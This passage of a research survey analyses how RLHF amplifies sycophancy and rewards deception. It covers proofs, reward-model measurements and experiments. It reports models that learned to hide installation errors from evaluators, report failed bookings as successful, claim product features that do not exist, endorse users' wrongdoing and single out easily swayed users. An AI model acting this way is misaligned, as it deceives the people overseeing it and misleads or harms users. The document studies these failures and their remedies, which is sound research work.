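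The objective is part of the cause, because it exaggerates moderate preferences when β is small. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) considers a person with no strong preference between two synonyms. If the person chooses one of them 52% of the time, a policy that starts from an even split will use that word 69% of the time after training at β = 0.1, and 98% of the time at β = 0.02. The paper concludes that, for the same reason, RLHF vastly over-represents the majority when a population disagrees.

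To protect variety, developers choose a larger β, stop training early, or raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely when the model generates text. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that collapse persists even when developers tune such remedies carefully. It attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which does not reward a policy for keeping several good answers rather than one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites work reporting that raising the temperature cannot restore variety that training has removed.

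Some loss of variety is desirable. If a base policy gives ten different answers and seven are bad, a good training method should make its output more uniform. One experiment in the same review found that, among high-quality outputs alone, preference-tuned models kept more diversity. Collapse is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared the variety of models' outputs with that of the text they were meant to match, and found some models too uniform and others too varied. Further training on examples moved both kinds towards the target. The paper also cites evidence that variety shrinks at different stages in different model families, mainly during imitation in some and during DPO in others.

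When many people use the same model, their writing can become more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote essays with InstructGPT produced a less diverse set of essays.

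## Proofs about optimising one evaluator's approval

Proofs can show what happens when the raters' own judgements are wrong, which gold-reward experiments cannot. Most of the results in this section assume the developer has unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them as well as possible. The remaining problems come from the evaluator, who may be biased or see too little. Hiring more raters does not help if they all share the bias or the limited view, so a crowd can count as one evaluator here.

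### When training amplifies a behaviour

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a narrow form of it, in which a user's message conveys a false belief and the response endorses it. They ask when RLHF makes such agreement more common than it was under the base policy. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

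The answer follows from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which multiplies each response's probability under the base policy by a factor proportional to $w(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Let $g(y)$ measure any behaviour. For example, $g(y)$ could be 1 if the response agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise.

1. After training, the average of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,w] / \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[w]$.
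2. Before training, it was $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]$. Subtracting this and using a common denominator leaves $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[w]$ on top.
3. That expression is the definition of the covariance of $g$ and $w$.

So

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

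The denominator is always positive, so training increases a behaviour exactly when that behaviour is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the base policy's responses. The same argument holds if $g$ stands for another property, such as length or hedging, instead of sycophancy.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, such as agreeing with the user rather than correcting them, the formula gives the change in odds. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the responses that agree and $m_0$ is the average over those that correct the user.

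Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing response earns 0.5 more reward than every correction. At β = 0.25, the multiplier is $e^{0.5/0.25} = e^2 \approx 7.4$. The odds of agreement rise from 0.43 to 3.17, so the policy agrees 76% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, a reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters picking the agreeing response 62% of the time, so a fairly mild preference among raters is enough to cause this increase. The table shows results for other values of β and for a base policy that rarely agrees.

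| β | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that a base policy that already puts high probability on the correct answer leaves little to amplify. The right-hand column shows this for moderate optimisation, but the protection fades as β falls.

The condition is simpler when optimisation is weak, meaning β is large. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and agreement changes by roughly $p(1-p)\,\Delta/\beta$, where $p$ is the initial share of agreement and $\Delta$ is the mean reward of agreeing responses minus the mean reward of corrections. Under this mean-gap condition, agreement rises if $\Delta$ is positive and falls if it is negative. In the example at β = 5, the approximation and the exact formula both give a rise of 2.1 percentage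 points.

The mean gap can mislead under stronger optimisation, because exponentials give great weight to rare, very high scores. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 5. The mean gap favours agreement by 0.95. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 39% at β = 2 but falls to 1% at β = 0.5, because the policy then puts most of its probability on the corrections that score 5. Agreement can also rise when the mean gap favours corrections, if a few agreeing responses have extremely high scores.

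Similarly, best-of-n changes a behaviour by $n$ times its covariance with $U^{n-1}$, where $U$ is the share of base-policy responses that score no higher than the one in question. Only rank matters, so a tiny but consistent advantage is as damaging as a large one. If every agreeing response scored slightly higher than every correction, picking the best of four samples would raise agreement from 30% to $1 - 0.7^4$, which is again 76%.

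The covariance formula does not depend on idealised training. If $w$ is the ratio of any trained policy's probabilities to the base policy's, the same three steps give the change in any behaviour as a covariance with $w$. The idealisation is in assuming that $w$ is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which requires training to reach the exact optimum for every prompt separately. Under that assumption, the formula gives the direction in which the reward pushes on each prompt, but a real policy may not always follow it, because real training stops short of the optimum and one network answers all prompts. For example, a policy that learns to agree on some prompts might also agree more on prompts where the reward favours correction.

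The same formula can be applied to quality itself. If the reward equals true quality, the exponential of the reward rises with quality, so its covariance with quality cannot be negative and training cannot lower average quality. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves a version of this for a fixed objective, which is a good part of the theoretical case for RLHF. Gans then considers a reward that mixes quality with a spurious feature that raters favoured. Training then also shifts the policy towards the spurious feature, and as β falls this shift can dominate.

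Optimising for a single unbiased evaluator can still cause a loss if the evaluator's priorities change. Gans considers a reward that weights several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and shows that a policy strongly optimised for one set of weights does worse under another set than a system that waits for the weights and then picks the best response. The comparison favours the system that waits, because it ignores the effort of searching every possible response.

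### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

Optimisation can only amplify a tilt that the reward already has. To trace the tilt to the raters, Shapira and colleagues assume enough comparisons to reveal the exact probability that raters prefer any response to any other. If Bradley–Terry holds, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one over the other. Averaging over all pairs of an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correction $y_0$ gives

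$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right].$$

The left-hand side is the mean gap and the right-hand side measures the raters' bias, so the bias carries over unchanged into the mean gap. More data only makes the reward model reproduce the bias more accurately. Balancing the dataset between opposing opinions does not help either, because the raters are biased towards whatever the user believes and can favour agreement with users on both sides of a debate.

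The bias is an average of log-odds, so it can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, suppose 80% of agreeing responses beat a typical correction 70% of the time, while the other 20% are so fawning that they win only 2% of the time. Agreement then wins 56% of all comparisons, but the mean gap is −0.10 because the few heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins. By the mean-gap condition, training should reduce agreement, but this is true only for extremely weak optimisation. At β = 1, if all corrections score the same, agreement rises from 30% to 45%, since the policy drops the fawning responses and keeps the plausible ones. The exponential condition is therefore the one to check in practice.

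Real preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry exactly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which raters' average log-odds favour agreement but the best-fitting reward favours correction. They also prove that this cannot happen if the bias is large compared with the misfit. When the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.5 guarantees a positive mean gap as long as the reward model's predictions for these pairs are off by less than 4.5 percentage points on average, which is a demanding standard for a real reward model.

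Raters may favour agreement with a false claim because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. People who rate responses to their own prompts are bound to share the beliefs in those prompts, whereas independent raters may not, so comparing the two groups could test the second explanation. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that letting people rate responses to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models, but they have not tested this.

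### A minimal correction to the reward

Since removing bias from the raters is hard, Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward. They require that the trained policy agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy did. Many policies satisfy this, including the base policy itself, so they choose the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The solution is unique, and developers could reach it by ordinary RLHF after subtracting a penalty from every response that agrees with a false belief:

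$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the 30% example, $m_1/m_0 = e^2$ and β = 0.25, so the penalty is 0.5. This cancels the advantage of agreement and returns the probability of agreement to 30%. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities that RLHF set among the agreeing responses or among the corrections, so whatever else RLHF taught the policy about good answers survives within each group. If scores vary within the groups, the right penalty differs from the mean gap. For the fawning responses, the mean gap is −0.10, but the penalty at β = 1 is 0.63.

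The correction prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not reduce any already present in the base policy. It is also minimal only in terms of KL divergence, which need not match what users would notice or mind. Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which keeps average agreement at its original level.

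In practice, it is hard to apply the penalty to the right responses. A developer must know which prompts contain a false belief and have a detector that recognises agreement even when a response endorses the belief only through framing or omission. Training would then optimise against the detector, which the model could exploit as it could any learned reward. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. This result supports penalties of this kind, but not the claim that this one preserves the most.

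### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether existing reward models have the tilt. They used factual questions from SycophancyEval, a benchmark built on question sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, with user pressure added in two ways. In 5,451 prompts the user suggested or doubted an answer while admitting to being unsure, and in 2,888 the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the team generated 128 responses, instructing the model to support the user in half of them and to stick to the facts in the other half. They then scored the responses with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

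Agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The share favouring agreement was slightly larger for the direct challenges and similar across the three reward models, so the larger models were no better. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on both the number of prompts where agreement has the higher reward and the size of the difference in reward on each prompt.

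The team next split the prompts by the sign of the mean gap and applied best-of-n to a different model, a version of Llama 3 trained only by imitation. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Across the full set of prompts, a version of the same model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the imitation-only version.

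These results are weaker evidence about human bias than about reward models. No human raters took part, so only the proof supports the link from raters' bias to the reward. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions and may also differ in length or warmth, which the team did not control for. One of the three reward models belongs to the DeBERTa family, and in the experiment described earlier a DeBERTa model chose between mathematics solutions almost entirely by length. Some prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one question asks for the model's favourite colour. The best-of-n test used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to select the responses, so it mainly shows that the tilt carries over from one model's responses to another's.

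### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An unbiased evaluator can still reward the wrong thing if it sees only part of what the policy did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a policy that acts in several steps while the evaluator sees only a partial record, such as a log file. Let $G$ be the true total reward of everything that happened. The evaluator estimates how likely each possible sequence of events is given the record, and judges by the resulting expected value of $G$, written $G_{\text{obs}}$. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$ and trains the policy to look good to the evaluator, whether or not the true reward is high.

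Write $J$ for a policy's average true reward and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent reward. On any single occasion the evaluator may overestimate or underestimate. Let $E^+$ be the average overestimate, counting zero when there is none, and $E^-$ the average underestimate. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy, here the truly best one:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher $E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better partly by making the evaluator overestimate it more.
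- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $E^-$ and a lower $J$. It gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is.

Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything. The central theorem covers records that are fully determined by what happened. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of the two failures.

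The proof is simple arithmetic. For every policy, overestimates minus underestimates equal apparent reward minus true reward, or $E^+ - E^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J$. The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher. It must therefore have a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$ or both.

In one example, a software agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and may now try to install CUDA, a package that depends on them. Success earns 10 more points and failure loses 5. The agent can also run the installation with an option that discards error messages, and a failure hidden this way loses one more point. A hidden failure leaves the same log as if the agent had never tried. The table shows the true and apparent value of each choice in two cases. In the first, the installation works half the time and the evaluator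 thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure. In the second, the installation works 10% of the time and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

| Agent's choice | True value (50%, 50%) | Apparent value (50%, 50%) | True value (10%, 90%) | Apparent value (10%, 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try, with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
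| Try, with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the moderately suspicious evaluator, RLHF picks the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. To deter it, the evaluator would have to put the chance that silence hides a failure above five in six. But in the right-hand columns, where the installation is too likely to fail to be worth attempting, an evaluator that suspicious would mistake stopping for a hidden failure. RLHF then picks the policy that attempts the installation with errors visible, even though the agent should stop, which is overjustification.

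In a second example, a successful installation of another package, NumPy, is silent by default, and no amount of trust from the evaluator leads to the desired behaviour. The installation works half the time, and producing a detailed log subtracts 1 point. If the evaluator puts the chance that silence means success below 30%, the agent produces the unwanted log as proof. With more trust than that, the agent skips the installation and still gets credit for it.

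Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator calculates expected values correctly. People do not, and the paper expects real evaluators to do no better. It also gives a case in which RLHF would not reach the best policy however the evaluator chose between the visible records. The theorem leaves out the KL penalty, which would slow these failures but not reverse them. Suppose the base policy always attempts the CUDA installation and hides errors one time in ten. In the first scenario hiding looks 1 point better, so training at β = 0.25 multiplies the odds of hiding by $e^4$ and raises its frequency to 86%. DPO has the same problem, because it fits the same judgements.

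The result depends most on the assumption that the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed while the policy changes. If evaluators knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true reward would be equal on average and both failures would disappear. Raters who learned that the agent always hides its errors would treat silence as a sign of failure, so hiding errors would no longer raise the agent's ratings. New comparisons therefore help here only if the raters learn how the current policy behaves.

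Evaluators often see only part of what they judge. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT users who rate an answer without seeing the web pages it draws on. According to *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), evaluators of AI agents have to rely on partial evidence because inspecting every action takes a lot of resources. Whether a given policy learns to hide failures depends on what its raters infer from missing information, and only experiments with people can establish what they infer.

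A developer could try to model what the evaluator believes and correct for it. Lang and colleagues did this for a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. They tested four versions of the two examples. Ordinary RLHF had failed in all four, and the corrected method found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the comparisons did not contain enough information. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the comparisons determine only the average value of those two outcomes. A reward that overvalues success with error messages off, and undervalues success with them on to compensate, fits the data perfectly but still teaches the agent to hide errors. One of the three successes had a similar ambiguity, and the team attributes that success to luck.

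When there is no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Outside a toy example, though, nobody knows those beliefs, and they differ from person to person. Letting evaluators question the policy about what they did not see would avoid the need to model their beliefs, but it would require a reliable way to get truthful answers. Another option is to inspect some cases fully and use the partial view, which takes less effort, for the rest.

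## Experiments with human evaluators and users

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by showing people pairs of video clips and asking which looked better. The hand learned to hover in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the raters could judge depth.

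This anecdote comes from a single task, but it shows the partial-view problem with real people as the evaluators. The fix was easy because someone noticed the trick and one visual cue was enough to expose it. Mistakes in long texts and computer programs are harder to see.

### Wrong answers that raters fail to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model of similar size wrote a program to solve a given problem. The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The readers had three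 minutes per argument and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on earlier human judgements of the same task and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the quick checks that people tend to write.

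RLHF barely changed how often the answers were correct, but the raters approved them more often. The table gives percentages before and after RLHF, and its last column covers only questions the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
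| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

In the first row, the raters did worse than chance after RLHF. Their effort had not dropped, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. The trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence, while its wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the raters' own tests. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the model got better at the tasks and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

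However, the reading experiment had a serious flaw. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens (words or parts of words), when the average passage had about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could not check the answers against the text, and training could improve little except the persuasiveness of the policy's arguments. In a rerun of the original code, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

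Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, the full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. They tested only one of the three settings, did not repeat the human evaluation, and changed several things at once. When they truncated the passages again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little. Its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, however, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. Truncation was milder in the programming task, where it affected about a third of the problem descriptions.

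According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that truncation and limited information are part of realistic evaluation. This is a fair defence of the reward model, since real raters often cannot check a long source, but a weaker defence of the policy, because few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer. The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model after it has trained on a poor reward, but they are not good evidence that competently run RLHF has this effect.

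### Whether people prefer agreement

The raters in those experiments approved wrong answers because they missed the errors. Sycophancy could have a simpler source: people like to hear that they are right. Discussions of sycophancy often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that people prefer agreement, that models learn this preference, and that the resulting agreement harms users.

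In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to mark how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these marks. The regression correctly predicted 71% of the choices in comparisons it had not seen, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

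This regression does not separate agreement with users who are right, which is not a fault, from other agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a grader that first judges whether the user's claim is valid and then how far the response agrees with it. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of test items. The team, based at Meta, applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons where the preferred response was more agreeable minus the percentage where it was less agreeable.

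| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5 | 28.4 | 15.8 |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6 | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| Less agreeable | 24.9 | 19.8 | 14.3 |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Evaluators showed a real but weak preference for agreement. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. HH-RLHF raters favoured agreement much more when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user made an invalid moral claim. Chatbot Arena voters, however, strongly favoured responses that validated invalid claims about morals or relationships, which is worrying because these voters are ordinary users. Even a weak preference could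 be harmful, since by the amplification formula proved earlier, a consistent 59% preference could raise agreement from 30% to nearly two thirds at β = 0.25.

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters directly, using 266 common misconceptions. For each, raters chose between a response that corrected the misconception with an explanation and one that argued for it persuasively. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions and had no internet access, and the persuasive response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The result is therefore better evidence that people are easy to fool on unfamiliar subjects than that they enjoy agreement.

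Experiments on advice measure people's preference for endorsement more directly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared AI responses that endorsed a person's behaviour in a conflict with responses that disapproved of it. Participants rated the endorsing responses 9–15% higher in quality, reported somewhat more trust in the model, and were 13% more willing to return to it for similar questions.

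That comparison has no neutral condition, so people may have been penalizing disapproval rather than rewarding flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests the same explanation. In its user studies, participants discussed questions with an ordinary assistant, an "objective" one, or one of two sycophantic ones. They rated the objective assistant lower on respect and satisfaction than any of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one (3.73 versus 4.26). The ordinary and sycophantic assistants did not differ significantly on any of these measures. If this holds more widely, a developer could remove much of the flattery before users minded, though the ordinary assistant may have been fairly agreeable already.

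### Whether models learn the preference

Cheng and colleagues found that eleven released models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged that the poster behaved badly in every case, yet the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. These results show that models agree too much, but the tendency might come from pretraining text or from imitating demonstrations rather than from RLHF.

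Sharma and colleagues tracked three kinds of sycophancy while optimising against the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, to isolate the effect of preference training. During reinforcement learning, the policy increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it, and it more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. However, best-of-n sampling with the same reward model, applied to an earlier model, reduced both the repetition of mistakes and the tendency to change answers to suit the user. The policy was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training contributed too.

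The reward model scored the persuasive false response above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions, and above a correction with an explanation for almost half of the hardest ones. The team then told a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 responses. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses were sycophantic. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%.

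AI feedback can also teach a model to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values from a catalogue of about 3,600, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They wrote rubrics that either emphasised or played down each value, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on them. After 1,000 training steps, the rubrics that emphasised the values had produced 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that played them down. This is a small effect, given that the team had picked values likely to encourage agreement and that randomly chosen values both raised and lowered it.

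Much larger effects appear when a policy trains directly on ratings from users who are easily swayed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this with language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings: personal counselling, travel booking, advice on risky choices, and political questions. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage harmful wishes, report failed bookings as successful, leave out risks and endorse extreme opinions. The false booking reports resemble the hidden installation errors in the example by Lang and colleagues, because these users could not see what the booking tool had done.

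In that version, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback. For the counselling setting, the team then made only a small share of users exploitable and gave each user a background description that hinted at whether they were. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the policy learned to recognise them and behaved badly only with them. This follows from the objective, since a policy that can tell the two groups apart gets the most reward by treating them differently. Such targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. At 2%, the trained policy scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

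The experiment used simulated users designed to give exploitable feedback, so it shows the effect of optimising for such feedback but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about who will rate it. Chandna and colleagues doubt the evidence on paid raters but accept that training on user feedback has caused the problem in practice, as it did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

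Finally, a model can become more agreeable in use without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This was more than twice the effect of the rubrics chosen to cause such agreement, although the two experiments used different models.

### Whether agreement harms users

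Most of the experimental evidence on harm here comes from Cheng and colleagues, who ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns. The sycophantic model in this experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. Afterwards, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the effect of endorsement on these ratings.

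| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (−28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (−21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

Neither a warmer tone nor the label made a significant difference to these two outcomes. Participants trusted advice less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

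People may not notice when a model is sycophantic. Participants often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair, and the effects were stronger among those who thought the adviser more objective. According to Stanford (2026), where most of the team works, the models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to express support in neutral, academic language. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

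The harm is clearest in the imagined disputes, where the community had judged the participant's character to be in the wrong. In the live chats nobody knows who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. There was also no neutral condition, so the figures only compare endorsement with criticism, and part of the effect could be criticism making people more contrite than no advice would have. The team had trouble writing a neutral reply because participants tended to read such replies as mild endorsement. The outcomes are also intentions that participants stated straight after one exchange.

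*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, including one that lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI consistently made people feel good in the moment by giving them the sense of being understood that they associate with close friends and family. Over the three weeks, it did not make them more intellectually humble or more connected to their real relationships, though such support from other people usually does both. The paper argues that effortless understanding from a machine raises the standard by which people judge one another.

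Sycophantic models can also harm judgement outside relationships. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work, including by Rathje and colleagues, in which these models made people more confident.

These experiments show that agreement can harm people who like it, so developers cannot use satisfaction ratings to detect this harm. On their own, the experiments do not show that RLHF harms anyone, because none of them trained a model on the participants' approval.

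### Feedback after the consequences are known

If people approve of advice that they later regret, one remedy is to collect their ratings after they have seen the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that a rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the person expects to happen next, which the model can influence. A rating given after the outcome avoids this problem. Because waiting for real outcomes is slow and exposing people to bad ones may be unethical, their method has a language model simulate what would follow and shows this to the evaluator before asking for a rating. Even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to deceive, provided it is independent of what the assistant said, so that describing a product favorably does not improve the simulated outcome.

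The team tested this with a shopping assistant that could see the features and prices of three products while the customer could not. A language model played the customer and supplied the ratings. True utility was −1 if the customer bought something that lacked a required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. During ordinary RLHF on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, and the assistant learned to claim features the products lacked. With simulated hindsight, both satisfaction and true utility rose.

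Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained assistants. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the item.

| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

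The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a company that looked only at them would see no reason to prefer the honest assistant. This is the only experiment here that covers every step from training on approval to worse outcomes for real people, although the approval was simulated and the purchases were hypothetical.

Shopping suits the method unusually well because a product either has the required feature or lacks it, and the customer finds out at once. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many steps. In a quarrel between friends, the outcome may take months to appear, and people may never agree on whether it was good. Some evidence suggests that the honesty carries over to other tasks, though the differences are small. On a sycophancy test unrelated to shopping, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685,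 compared with 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight.

### Giving raters an AI assistant

Hindsight cannot help raters who would still not recognise an error afterwards. For such cases, researchers have tried giving raters a second model as an assistant. Wen and colleagues list several forms of help, including breaking a task into parts, generating test cases and writing critiques of an answer. McAleese and colleagues reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that critiques by language models help find errors in code written by such models. Another form is debate, in which models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate led to more truthful answers, even though the judges had not read the whole text.

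Wen and colleagues note that most studies of this assistance did not test it on subtle, misleading errors, although Saunders and colleagues (2022) did test critiques on them. An assistant that finds ordinary bugs may do worse on the errors that remain after a policy has been trained to win human approval, since people tend to miss those.

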